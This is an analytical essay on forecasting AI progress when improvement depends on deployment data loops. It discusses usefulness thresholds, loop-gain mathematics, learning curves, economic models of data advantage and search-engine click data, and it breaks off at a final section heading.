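# Forecasting AI progress when improvement depends on deployment: thresholds and data feedback loops

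## What is a deployment data loop, and why does it have a threshold?

A deployment data loop is a cycle in which people's use of a product yields data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. Business writers often call it a data flywheel. Search engines, film recommendations, driver-assistance systems and chatbots all have some version of it. For AI forecasters, the loop is a possible source of progress that depends on customers as well as on research and computing power. But it cannot start until the product is good enough for people to use.

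### One turn of the loop

Fin is a chatbot that answers customer-service questions for businesses. Its maker, the software company Intercom, wanted to build such a bot as soon as ChatGPT appeared, but GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, invented answers too often. Intercom reconsidered because of OpenAI's next model, GPT-4. One of Fin's builders guessed in Intercom's *Conversation starter* that GPT-4 made things up "maybe 10 times less". In its 2023 launch announcement, *Introducing Fin*, Intercom judged that the bot exceeded the accuracy many businesses require.

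On its first day, Fin had no conversations of its own to learn from. It relied on the help articles each business had written and on what GPT-4 had learned in training. These were its seed data, the data a developer has before deploying the product.

Usage data are records of what users do with a deployed product, such as clicks, corrections, ratings, conversations and driving logs. For Fin, they include the text of each conversation and the articles the bot retrieved to answer it. Doyle's *AI model training and fine-tuning*, a help page for Intercom's customers, says that the company removes names and other identifiers from the logs before training its own models on them. It leaves out conversations between a business's human agents and the public, so the bot learns only from exchanges in which it took part.

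In March 2026, Intercom replaced the outside model at the core of Fin with one it had trained itself, Apex 1.0. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026), one large games company's resolution rate, the share of conversations Fin settles without a human, rose from 68% to 75% overnight. Fin was by then resolving almost two million issues a week, all potential material for the next model. That model, Apex 2.0, produced 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer invented answers than Apex 1.0, according to Fin's product page. In June 2026, Salesforce agreed to buy the business for $3.6 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for $3.6B*).

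These figures come from the company selling the product, and they leave the size of the loop unclear. Apex 2.0 combined new training data with a stronger base model, and the company does not say how much each contributed. Fin's traffic may also have grown for reasons other than better answers. *TransAct* (2023), a paper by Pinterest engineers on a new recommendation model, gives more direct evidence on whether a better product increases use. It reports a larger gain when the whole site ran on the model than in an earlier test on part of the traffic. The paper attributes the difference to the loop, in which people clicked and saved more on the better feed and the model retrained on what they did. That explanation is plausible, but the engineers inferred it from the gap and did not run an experiment to isolate the loop's effect.

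The effect of each turn of the loop depends on two relations. The learning curve relates the amount of data to the quality of the product. For Fin, it would show the resolution rate against the number of logged conversations. The demand response is how much usage rises when quality rises by one unit. For Fin, this is how many more conversations businesses hand over when the resolution rate rises by a percentage point. Multiplying the slope of the learning curve by the demand response gives the loop gain, which determines whether the loop's improvements keep growing by themselves or only add to progress from other sources. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) similarly divides a product's value into what it offers without customer data and a part that grows with the number of past customers until it reaches a ceiling.

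Data loops also differ in whose product improves. In across-user learning, a developer uses one customer's data to improve the product for all customers. In Hagiu and Wright's example, Google Maps uses every driver's movements to improve the traffic predictions that all drivers see. In within-user learning, the data improve the product only for the customer who supplied them, as when a Nest thermostat learns one household's habits. Learning from Fin's pooled logs is across-user. A company that buys a walled-off, customised chatbot gets within-user learning, which makes it steadily harder for the company to switch, as Hagiu (2024) pointed out in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*. Only across-user learning gives a new customer a better product on the first day, so the rest of the argument about AI progress relies mostly on it.

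### Processes that resemble the loop

In a data loop, new users make the product more valuable only if somebody uses the records of their use to improve it. People often call this a network effect, but in the standard case of a network effect, the telephone, each new subscriber makes the product more valuable even if the handset never improves. The economist Jeffrey Rohlfs analysed that case in 1974, and *Mechanisms of intermediary platforms* (2020) summarises his finding that a telephone is useless if nobody else has one.

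Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that this difference makes the data loop the weaker of the two. A rival who lacks users can buy data or write a better algorithm, whereas a rival telephone network has to win over the subscribers themselves, so starting from nothing is less of an obstacle with a data loop. The loop also needs constant work, because someone has to gather, clean and secure the data and keep the algorithms competitive. Hagiu contrasts this with Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, which took in roughly $660 million in 2021 with about 50 employees and hardly any new features. The data loop does have one advantage, which is that past users still matter. When a driver deletes Google Maps, the data they contributed remains useful, at least until the roads change, whereas a subscriber who gives up the telephone no longer adds value to the network.

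Falling production costs can create a similar loop. Manufacturers' costs fall as they gain experience, so they can lower prices and sell more, which brings more experience. Hagiu and Wright note that data raise what customers will pay instead of lowering what the firm spends. Because of this difference, a manufacturer with high early costs can sell at a loss for a while and learn from the sales, but a product whose mistakes cost customers more than it saves them is hard to give away.

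The loop also differs from the use of AI to speed up AI research inside a laboratory. There, models write code and run experiments that lead to better models, and this cycle can run without outside customers. The two overlap slightly when a laboratory trains on logs of its own staff at work, but a forecaster who treats them as the same will count the same progress twice, or will wrongly assume that a laboratory must release its models to benefit from them.

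### Where the threshold comes from

The usefulness threshold is the level of quality below which a product gets too little use to produce a meaningful flow of data. The most obvious reason is that people try a poor product and leave. Users would presumably have left Fin if Intercom had released the version built on GPT-3.5.

The need to check outputs is a less visible reason for the threshold, and it may be the main one for AI that does professional work. A person who cannot trust an output has to read it, and reading takes time whether or not the output is good. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on tasks from many occupations, calculates the speedup when an expert tries the model, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the result falls short. Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out from those numbers that review time alone limits the speedup from GPT-5 to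 3.6 times, however good the answers. That limit means review takes about 28% of the time the expert would need for the whole task (one divided by 3.6), so trying the model first saves time only if the expert accepts more than about 28% of its outputs. GPT-5 was only modestly past that point, with a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times after counting the time to redo failures. The "roughly 100x" speedup in OpenAI's announcement leaves out the time for review and for redoing failures.

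There is a second, much higher threshold, at which people can stop checking the model's drafts. Lijo calculates the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves by dividing the average time needed to find an error by the time lost if it goes uncaught minus the time needed to repair it. With Lijo's figures of five minutes to find an error, ten to repair it and 600 lost if it goes uncaught, that rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that a model has reached it, people would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error.

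Developers themselves hold a product back when its errors are dangerous rather than expensive. Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* gives the example of driver-assistance systems such as Mobileye's. A moderate amount of driving data might make such a system 90% accurate, and far more might make it 99% accurate. Most of the economic value comes from the last gains in accuracy, because a system that fails in a rare dust storm is not safe enough to deploy widely. As data accumulates, value therefore stays low for a long time and climbs only after the fast early gains in accuracy have slowed.

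The law can also restrict deployment. In many places a driverless car or medical device needs official permission before the public can use it, and a regulator's standard may be stricter than a customer's. After release, legal and contractual limits can restrict which data a company trains on. Doyle's page lists customers whose conversations Intercom never trains on, including those with the contract that American law requires for handling health records, those whose data is hosted in the EU or Australian regions, and anyone who has opted out. These customers add nothing to the loop, however much they use Fin.

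### Sharp for one buyer, gradual for a market

In Lijo's formula, the error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile depends heavily on how much trouble an escaped error causes. If an escaped error causes one hour of trouble instead of ten, that rate is 10%. If it causes a hundred hours, the rate is about 0.08%. The same model can therefore be ready to work unsupervised in one office and far from ready in another. At launch, Intercom warned that some customers could accept no risk of a wrong answer and might not want Fin yet.

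For any one buyer, the change can be abrupt. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so the best share is either none or all of it. A tiny improvement in the AI, or in the worker's ability to spot errors, can tip the choice from one to the other. Lijo found something similar in a small experiment with an AI model as the reviewer. As the stated error rate of the drafts rose, the reviewer went from checking nothing to checking everything, close to the break-even point implied by its instructions. People may well switch less sharply. When Lijo told the reviewer that drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, it skipped most of its checks, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure,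 compared with none when it was given the true reliability. Use therefore depends on what users believe about quality, and they can believe a product has passed the threshold before it has.

Each buyer may start using a model abruptly, once it meets their standard, but because standards differ, total use rises gradually. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers, who judged the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. Workers thought a manager would accept 60% of the outputs unedited as minimally sufficient. The share fell to 49.7% at the standard of an average worker and 27% at a superior standard. At the minimal standard, success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The leading models improved steadily over time. On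 tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, their success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

This is good evidence that acceptable quality arrives gradually across an economy, but weaker evidence about use, because the raters were imagining how a manager would judge the work and nobody had to rely on it. Mertens and colleagues also restricted the study to tasks where a language model looked likely to save time. The gradual arrival also depends on quality standards varying. Where a regulator sets one standard for everyone, as with driverless cars in a given state, a whole market can open at once.

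A deployment data loop starts more easily when customers differ in how good a product must be before they will use it. Tolerant customers adopt it first, and their data may improve it enough for stricter customers. The data helps less when the stricter customers' cases are unlike the tolerant customers' cases, and that difference is often why they are stricter.

### What the early data leave out

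To predict how fast a product will improve after the threshold, a forecaster needs the slope of the learning curve for usage data and the demand response. Neither can be measured before the threshold, because there is almost no usage. A developer may have plenty of other data, but they come from a different situation. Hagiu and Wright describe x.ai, a start-up (unrelated to Elon Musk's company) whose software agent arranged meetings by email. When asked whether Google's enormous store of calendars and emails was a threat, its founder, Dennis Mortensen, replied that Google had no data at all for this purpose, because its records didn't show how people respond when a software agent proposes a time. A developer can collect those responses only once the agent is in use.

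Extrapolating the early trend can make a forecast too pessimistic or too optimistic. A forecaster looking at Mobileye's accuracy curve might conclude that progress is running out just as the product is about to become valuable, and one looking at early revenue might conclude that nothing is happening. An optimist can assume any slope for the period after launch, because there is no data yet to contradict it.

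Data from after the threshold are also easy to misread. Fin's average resolution rate rose from 23% for the first version to 51% by October 2024, according to The Letter Two's *'It Delivers'* (2024). A good part of that rise may have come from general models improving independently of Fin's customers, rather than from a data loop, because Fin ran on other companies' models throughout and the 51% came with a switch from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's Claude. When Intercom did train its own answering model on its own data, the advantage was small. VentureBeat reported a resolution rate of 73.1% for Apex 1.0, against 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. That two-point difference measures only what Intercom gained by swapping the model, and excludes whatever its engineers had already learned about the rest of the system from three years of customer conversations.

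Those two points bear on a different forecast from the earlier rise. One forecast is how good the best available system will become, and the other is how far one company will stay ahead of its rivals. Most writing on data loops comes from economists and investors, who care about the second. Intercom's own announcement, for example, includes an estimate of "at least a year head start" over competitors.

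The competitive advantage a firm gets from its data can change independently of how much the technology improves. Speech-recognition programs once had to learn each user's voice, and the best known, Dragon, grew more accurate the longer a person used it. Researchers then trained general systems on existing databases, and these needed little or no practice with a new speaker. Hagiu and Wright rightly present this as a case of vanishing competitive advantage, but the technology improved enormously over the same years. Conversely, learning from each user's own data can make customers less likely to leave while the product stays the same for new users. In an article that Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge* summarises, Hagiu calls data loops "not as powerful or as enduring" as network effects, but he is talking about how well they protect a firm. If rivals can copy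 the improvements or buy similar data, a loop could make every firm's product better without protecting any of them.

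## When does the loop speed up progress, and when does it level off?

A deployment data loop can improve a product once, or it can make the product improve faster from then on. Only the second effect compounds, and the two are hard to tell apart in the first year or two after launch. A small model with round numbers illustrates where they diverge, though no real product follows its equations exactly.

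### A small model of the loop

Let Q be a product's quality, in points on whatever scale its makers use, and let t be time in years. Quality has two sources:

Q = g·t + b·ln D

The first term adds g points a year and represents progress from everything except the product's own use, such as research, faster chips and purchased data. The second term is the learning curve, where D is the accumulated data, including seed data, and ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points (2.3 times b), so going from a thousand logged conversations to ten thousand helps as much as going from one million to ten million.

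The data come from usage, so none arrive until quality, Q, passes the usefulness threshold. Above the threshold, they arrive at a rate proportional to exp(c·Q), where c is the demand response. If c is 0.05, each extra point of quality raises usage, and therefore the amount of data collected per year, by about 5%.

Suppose researchers raise quality by an extra point. Usage goes up by a fraction c, and once the extra usage has lasted a while, the stock of data is larger by the same fraction. According to the learning curve, that adds b·c points. Those points attract more usage, and the resulting data add another (b·c)² points, and so on. The product b·c is the loop gain, G. If G is below 1, each round adds less than the last, and one point from research eventually becomes 1/(1 − G) points in total.

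Steady progress works the same way. If quality rises by q points a year, the flow of data grows at the rate c·q. In the long run the stock grows at that rate too, because recent data swamp the old. The learning curve then contributes b·c·q points a year, which is G·q. Total progress is therefore q = g + G·q, or

q = g/(1 − G)

Suppose a product gains 4 points from every tenfold increase in data, so that b is 4/2.3, or 1.74. Each point brings 5% more usage, and research adds 10 points a year. The loop gain is 1.74 × 0.05 = 0.087, so quality rises by 10/(1 − 0.087) = 10.95 points a year instead of 10. The loop supplies less than a tenth of the progress. A loop gain of 0.5 would double the rate to 20 points a year, but the product would have to gain 23 points from every tenfold increase in data instead of 4, or usage would have to rise by a third for every point instead of 5%.

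G doesn't depend on the quality scale, since doubling the number of points on the scale doubles b and halves c. G is the percentage by which usage rises when the stock of data grows by 1%, so a company could in principle measure it without defining a point of quality. If Pinterest's engineers correctly explained the gap between their partial test and their full launch, that gap showed some of the effect of the loop's later rounds.

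In the model, a product below the threshold stays there if g is zero, however large its loop gain would have been, but eventually crosses if g is positive. If no rival has taken the users in the meantime, a product that crosses late gradually catches up with an identical one that crossed early, because most of the data in both stocks is recent.

### The burst after launch

At launch the stock of data is small, so early usage multiplies it quickly. Suppose the seed data are equal to one month of usage data, and usage stays flat after launch. After a year the stock equals 13 months of usage data, and the learning curve has added 1.74 × ln 13, or 4.5 points. In the second year the stock grows from 13 months to 25, which adds only 1.1 points. Research adds another 10 points each year, so the product improves by 14.5 points in its first year and 11.1 in its second.

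Nothing compounds in this example, because usage never rises. But a forecaster who saw only the first year could easily conclude that deployment had raised the rate of progress by almost half. The burst is even larger when seed data are a poor substitute for data from real use, as they were for the meeting-scheduling agent that needed to know how people reply to software. The stock of useful data is then close to zero at launch, and the first few months of use multiply it many times over.

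### Runaway growth and the size of the market

When the loop gain G reaches 1, the rounds of improvement no longer shrink, and the formula g/(1 − G) stops applying. At exactly 1, with some outside progress, the yearly improvement grows exponentially. Above 1, quality in the equations becomes infinite by a finite date. With the learning curve in the example, G would reach 1 only if each added point of quality brought nearly 80% more usage.

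A real product would run out of new customers first. Once everyone who might use it does so as much as they want, data arrive at a constant rate. The stock of data then grows by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage, and because quality depends on the logarithm of the stock, each year's gain from data is smaller than the last. When the stock equals t years of data at full usage, the learning curve adds b/t points a year. Growth therefore falls back towards g, though the product keeps the quality it gained from the loop.

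In the example, quality rises by 10.95 points a year, which makes usage grow by about 73% a year. A product growing steadily at this rate takes five and a half years to go from a twentieth of its possible usage to all of it. The loop adds 5.2 points of quality over that period. Five years after the market is full, it is adding a quarter of a point a year.

A stronger loop reaches the same limit sooner. If the learning curve is steep enough to make G equal to 0.5, with everything else unchanged, quality rises by 20 points a year and the market fills in three years. The loop has contributed 30 points by then, but five years after the market fills, total progress has slowed to 11.7 points a year. In both cases, the loop's contribution while the market fills is b times the logarithm of the factor by which usage can grow, here 20. For forecasts beyond a few years, how much usage can still grow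 therefore matters as much as the loop gain.

A company can also expand that room without adding customers, by recording more from each use or finding new uses for the product. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, point out that larger firms gain more from better data collection because they have more transactions to collect from. If firms can pay for better collection, the loop gets stronger. But this only delays the slowdown unless data per use can keep multiplying indefinitely.

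### Data that go out of date

So far we have assumed that data never loses value. Suppose instead that the stock of data loses a fixed share δ of its value each year. Without outside progress, and with G below 1, quality then levels off, because doubling the stock doubles the yearly loss but less than doubles the inflow of new data. With a loop gain of 0.087, the inflow rises by only 6%. Quality stops rising when losses match the inflow, at b·ln(k/δ)/(1 − G), where k is the yearly flow of data at zero quality. Halving δ would raise this level by 1.3 points in the example, but quality would still level off.

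Outside progress changes the picture. With g above zero and a market that can still expand, quality again rises at g/(1 − G) in the long run, from a somewhat lower level. Ageing does make the gains depend on continued use. If data lose 30% of their value a year and the users leave, the example product loses about 0.6 points a year of what it learned from them. (The 30% is the rate at which, according to Farboodi and Veldkamp, accounting rules write off data, by treating them like software.)

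When data age and the loop gain is above 1, there is a second threshold, set by the stock of data. Below it, data go stale faster than new data come in, and the product declines even though people are using it. Above it, growth reinforces itself until the market is full. A product could therefore be useful enough to attract customers but still too small to replace its data as they go stale.

The fixed rate δ is a simplification, and Farboodi and Veldkamp derive the rate from a more basic assumption. In their model a firm uses data to forecast a moving target, such as what its customers want. Let Ω be the precision of its forecast, meaning one divided by the expected squared error. If the firm learns nothing new for a period, it loses this share of its precision:

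1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω)

Here ρ measures how persistent the target is, and σ² is the variance of its random movement each period. In the simplest case, ρ is 1 and the target wanders with no pull back to an average. A firm then loses 9% of its precision in one period if its squared error is ten times σ², half if it equals σ², and 91% if it is a tenth of σ². Better-informed firms therefore lose a larger share of their precision. However much old data a firm has, its expected squared error in predicting the next period's target is at least σ².

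How fast data lose their relevance depends on the subject. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) reports that the rate at which text became less relevant for predicting conversations varied widely between Reddit forums. Text from the history forum hardly lost any relevance. The study concludes that a continuing flow of data is worth more than a fixed stock when data age quickly.

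*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), which models AI that does people's jobs, makes the opposite assumption. It lets data keep their value forever, on the grounds that a system that has learned to do a task can always do it. This seems reasonable for a stable skill but much less so for traffic, fashion or news. Most products need both stable skills and current information, so a single ageing rate for all of a product's data will probably be wrong for much of what the product does.

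### Why learning curves flatten

The logarithm in the model is an assumption, but the long tail offers a reason for it. Suppose a product fails on each kind of case the first time it comes up and handles that kind correctly afterwards. Suppose also that the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to i^(−α), with α greater than 1. If α is 2, the most common kind makes up 61% of cases, the second 15% and the third 7%. The hundredth turns up about once in 16,000 cases.

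After n cases, the product has almost certainly met the kinds that turn up much more often than once in n cases, and it has missed most of those that are much rarer. The dividing line falls at a rank r proportional to n^(1/α), because that is where the frequency has dropped to 1/n. All the kinds beyond rank r together make up a share of cases proportional to r^(−(α−1)). Putting the first expression into the second gives the share of cases the product has not yet learned to handle:

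unseen share ∝ n^(−(1 − 1/α))

If α is 2, the exponent is −1/2, so 100 times as many cases cuts failures by a factor of 10. With a heavier tail, such as α = 1.5, the same reduction takes 1,000 times as many cases.

Hutter (2021) derived this result in *Learning Curve Theory* for a simple program that stores every labelled example it receives. Novikov (2026) derives it in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* for any learner whose experience is a list of mastered situations, and notes that researchers had already reached the same formula from studies of debugging, assembly and repair work. Under Novikov's version, which includes the constant, the product with α of 2 still fails on about 0.7% of cases after the first 10,000 and 0.07% after a million.

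Without the tail of rare cases, the same product's failures would shrink exponentially. If there were 1,000 equally common kinds of case, it would fail on only one in 22,000 cases after its first 10,000 cases. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mostly on how often different situations occur, and only secondarily on the learner.

The power law fits the small model exactly if each point of quality means a fixed percentage cut in failures. With α of 2 and 4 points per tenfold increase in data, each point cuts failures by a quarter. Quality measured in points then keeps rising with the logarithm of the data. But the gains in the share of cases handled nearly vanish. Going from 10,000 cases to a million removes about 0.6 percentage points of failures, and the next hundredfold increase removes 0.06.

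Which scale matters depends on the users. People who barely notice one failure in a thousand won't use a product more when its failure rate drops to one in two thousand. Their demand response falls as quality rises, the loop gain falls with it, and the loop saturates even though the product is still improving. If even rare failures are dangerous, as in driver assistance, the demand response may instead stay low for years before it rises. A loop gain measured at one level of quality can therefore be a poor predictor of the loop gain at another.

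The long tail also means that most usage data are repeats. The unseen share is the chance that the next case is new, so after a million cases only about seven in every 10,000 new records are new to the example product. Novikov observes that learning curves can become exponential again if the learner selects its examples so that each removes a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty. A developer who can find the seven useful records, or create cases like them, needs far less data than one who trains on all usage data.

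A limitation of Hutter's and Novikov's models is that their learners only memorise, while modern AI systems generalise from one kind of case to another. Novikov lists skill transfer and generalisation among the things the model leaves out, and Hutter calls his own model a toy. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied neural networks, which do generalise, on artificial data with a layered structure a little like that of language.

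Their results support the long-tail explanation for classification but count against it for predicting the next token (roughly, the next word). When the networks classified examples and all features were about equally common, the learning curve was S-shaped. With a long tail of rare features, it became a power law with the same exponent as in the memorising model, but only after a long early phase. When the networks predicted the next token, the learning curve was a power law even without a long tail, and adding one did not change its long-run slope. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, so the long tail of features may not set the pace of their basic training. It better explains the progress of products whose developers have to fix a list of distinct failures.

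Novikov shows that at least three different causes produce the same power law: situations that differ in frequency, learners that differ in speed, and training in which some parts of the error shrink faster than others. A forecaster who fits a power law to a product's error rate can therefore extrapolate it, but cannot tell from the curve's shape whether more users would help.

Curves can also level off because learners forget. Novikov analyzes a system that sometimes loses a skill when it meets the same situation again. If it masters an unfamiliar situation 90% of the time and loses a familiar one 10% of the time, it ends up handling 90% of cases, however much data it gets. The useful information may also run out early. Hagiu and Wright say this is common, partly because better algorithms need less data and partly because a few big farms, hospitals or law firms can sometimes supply all the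 data a product needs.

### What economic theory adds

The small model has one product and no rivals, prices or investment decisions. Economists have added these, mostly to find out which firm wins, so their results relate less directly to the rate of progress.

Hagiu and Wright circulated their model of data-enabled learning in 2020 and published it in 2023. In the model, two firms compete on price for a fixed number of customers in every period, and each firm's product improves as it serves more customers. The winner is the firm whose product would create more total value if it sold to everyone from now on, with later value counting for less. A firm with less data can therefore win. Suppose data can eventually add 10 dollars of value per customer to the leader's product and 15 dollars to the follower's, because the follower has a better way of learning. If both firms are patient enough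 and their products are otherwise equal, the follower wins by selling at a loss until it catches up.

Moving two competing firms further along the same learning curve can help either the leader or the follower, depending on where they start. Hagiu and Wright consider an S-shaped curve, in which a firm learns nothing until it has served a minimum number of customers, then learns steadily, then stops learning. Suppose a new technique brings both firms closer to the point where learning starts. This helps the leader, because its advantage begins sooner. Once both firms are past that point, being closer to the point where learning stops helps the follower, because the leader has less time left to benefit from its lead.

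The important assumption for forecasting the technology is that the number of customers is fixed. The winning firm gains one period's worth of customers each period, however good its product becomes. Its lead reinforces itself, but the total flow of data never rises, so the loop gain for the technology as a whole is zero. A company can therefore have a data flywheel that doesn't speed up progress in its field.

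Prices also weaken the loop. In this model, the winner raises its price to capture the full value of what it learns, so customers get no better deal as the product improves. With less extreme competition, the winner would presumably pass on part of the gain. But usage still depends on both quality and price, so a company that charges for every improvement will gain less usage from it than one that gives its product away.

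*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) reaches a gloomier conclusion by treating improvement as a choice. In its model, two firms take turns deciding how much to invest in quality, and data make investment cheaper. Each improvement costs extra in proportion to the share of customers the firm lacked in the previous period, so a firm that had the whole market pays nothing extra. If the competition goes on long enough, one firm dominates the market for almost any initial difference in quality.

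The larger effect on progress comes next, when the loser gives up because it knows the winner can match any improvement at lower cost. The winner then has little reason to keep improving. In one of their examples, it stops investing altogether, and its data serve only to deter the rival from returning. In the small model's terms, a strong loop has lowered g. A forecaster who adds the loop's contribution to an unchanged rate of outside progress would miss this effect.

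Prüfer and Schottmüller's result depends on quality having no upper limit. They acknowledge that with a limit, the follower would catch up as the leader approached it, so the loop would not tip the market. They also find that making firms share their data removes the cause of tipping, since both firms then face the same costs. Hagiu and Wright are less sure that sharing helps customers, because a follower that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to cut prices to win its own customers.

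In the small model, quality rises 4 points with each tenfold increase in data. If ten equal firms keep their data separate, each has a tenth of the total, so each product is 4 points worse than it would be if the firms pooled their data. Pooling would directly close that gap once, but it would not raise the long-run rate of improvement.

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, by contrast, total usage can grow. Many small firms take market prices as given, and better forecasts let them make better goods. Better goods earn more per unit, so the firms produce more and collect more data. A new firm with little data can get stuck because its goods are poor, so it has little reason to make many and learns slowly. If its first goods are bad enough, it must lose money before it can make a profit. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became profitable.

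Under the right conditions, such a firm's stock of knowledge follows an S-shaped path, growing slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. This pattern applies to a newcomer among established rivals, whose good products keep prices low. When all firms start without data, good products are scarce and prices are high, which encourages everyone to produce and learn. In the paper's simulation, knowledge across the whole economy then grows quickly from the start and levels off steadily. Forecasters should therefore be cautious about treating one company's slow start as evidence of a slow start for the technology.

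Growth from data stops in the long run. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that data alone could sustain growth only if two unlikely conditions both held: perfect forecasts make unlimited output possible, and nothing that matters for production is truly random. The small model assumes the first condition because it uses a logarithm, which has no upper limit, so enough data can raise quality to any level. Its long-run growth rate is therefore too high for any product whose value to users is limited, even if engineers can keep halving the product's failures.

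*Data-Driven Automation*, by Farboodi and colleagues, leaves out both the ceiling and the ageing of data. Machines' productivity at a task rises as a power of the data on that task, with diminishing returns but no limit. Data accumulate whenever a human or machine does the task, so workers generate the data that train their replacements, and the main model has no usefulness threshold. A variant in a footnote adds a threshold by assuming that machines produce nothing until they have enough data.

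With a fixed amount of capital, automation in Farboodi and colleagues' model is powerful but eventually slow, and the share of tasks that people do shrinks only as a power law in time. If the economy can reinvest its output in more machines, growth becomes explosive, with output reaching infinity in finite time. Each increase in output pays for more machines, which do more tasks and generate more data, so investment in effect removes the limit of a fixed market. The result also depends on how a model's statistical errors affect its economic value. Farboodi and colleagues assume that productivity rises in proportion to a power of one divided by the error, which they call a substantial assumption.

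| Model | Can total usage grow? | Do data age? | Is there a ceiling on quality? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagiu and Wright | No | No | Yes, in the main version | The firm that can create more value over time wins |
| Prüfer and Schottmüller | No | Yes, completely after one period | No | One firm dominates, then innovation nearly stops |
| Farboodi and Veldkamp | Yes | Yes | Yes, under ordinary assumptions | Growth from data ends |
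| Farboodi and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Explosive growth if capital accumulates |

None of these papers tests its model's assumptions about ageing data and productivity ceilings against a real AI product, yet the results depend mostly on those assumptions. Explosive growth, for instance, requires that data never age, productivity has no ceiling, and capital accumulates.

Farboodi and Veldkamp allow one exception to their limit. If firms use data for research, better forecasts make each new advance larger, and every advance builds on the previous one. Data can then sustain growth even after the stock of data has stopped growing. In the small model, this would mean that usage data raise g itself, as well as moving the product along its learning curve. Using logs to correct one kind of wrong answer gives a one-time gain, but using them to find a better training method could improve every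 later version, including versions for people who never used the original product.

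## Have more users made search engines better?

Researchers have studied the data feedback loop more closely in web search than in most products. Search engines record what people click, several teams have analysed the logs, and the value of those logs was a central issue in the US government's case against Google. More searches improve the results, mostly for rare queries. But better results seem to attract few extra users, so the loop is weak.

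### How clicks train a ranking

A search engine crawls the web to build an index of pages, and it uses clicks to help decide which pages to show first for each query. When someone types a query and clicks a link, the engine adds one to a count for that pair of query and link. Links with high counts can then move up the page for the next person. The counts are noisy, because people tend to click whatever is at the top and sometimes open a page they don't want. An engine needs a fair number of clicks on a query before the counts are useful.

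Popular queries soon supply enough clicks, but many rare ones never do. The table below covers one week of searches in April 2020 by German users of software from Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. The figures come from *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* by Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2023), who sorted the queries into five groups by popularity.

| Group | Share of distinct queries | Average searches per query in the week | Share of all searches |
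|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Second | 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Third | 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Rarest | 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

The two rarest groups account for 74% of searches, so an engine that handles only popular queries well will often disappoint its users. But a query that came up only once among Cliqz's users might come up thousands of times at Google. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a year of logs from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, queries with fewer than 100 searches made up about 39% of the total. An engine with more users has enough data on a larger share of its searches, which is the main way extra users could help it.

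Engines can also learn about a rare query from similar ones. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant". As far as the researchers could tell, two large engines gave excellent answers the first time anyone typed it, because both had plenty of data on Pasadena, restaurants and Ethiopian food. Counting only searches for an exact phrase therefore understates how much relevant data an engine has.

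### One algorithm, twelve amounts of data

Google's results may be better because it has more data or because it has better software, and it is hard to tell which from ordinary logs. Klein and colleagues arranged for Cliqz to keep its software fixed while varying the data. They drew 1,000 queries at random from each of the five groups. Cliqz produced results for all 5,000 queries with twelve amounts of click data, from its full store down to a thousandth of it. The researchers also collected unpersonalised results for the same queries from Google and Bing.

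Two research assistants and 563 online workers then rated the top five results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which engine had produced them. On average, four people judged each set of results. For Cliqz, the raters saw results produced with five of the twelve amounts of data: 100%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 1%.

Overall, the raters put Google first, Bing second and Cliqz well behind. But the three engines were about equally good on the three more popular groups of queries, and nearly all of Cliqz's deficit came from the two rare groups. More data also helped Cliqz mainly on rare queries, where quality was still rising when it used all the data it had. On popular queries, a fifth of its data was enough for results about as good as it could produce. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the human ratings with a measure of how far Cliqz's top five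 links overlapped with Google's.

Klein and colleagues conclude that differences in quality between engines come largely from data rather than from algorithms. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that an engine as small as Cliqz would have gained from more data on rare queries. They did not test larger amounts of data than Cliqz had, and Google's advantage lies in that range. Google might also do better on rare queries because of a larger index or better language software.

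The way Cliqz removed data probably exaggerated the effect on rare queries. Cliqz multiplied each count by the chosen percentage and rounded down. At 50%, a link with ten clicks kept five, but a link with one click lost it. An engine with half as many users would still have recorded about half of those single clicks. Cliqz also introduced an error in the other direction by not retraining the part of its software that recognises similar queries, which kept what it had learned from the full data.

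Google may also have helped Cliqz do well on popular queries. Cliqz's software recorded people's searches and clicks on any search engine, so Cliqz could learn from clicks on Google's rankings. Even so, Cliqz announced shortly after the experiment that it was closing. The German finance ministry paid for the study, and Jens Prüfer, one of its authors, had already argued that dominant firms should be made to share their data.

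### Following new queries through the logs

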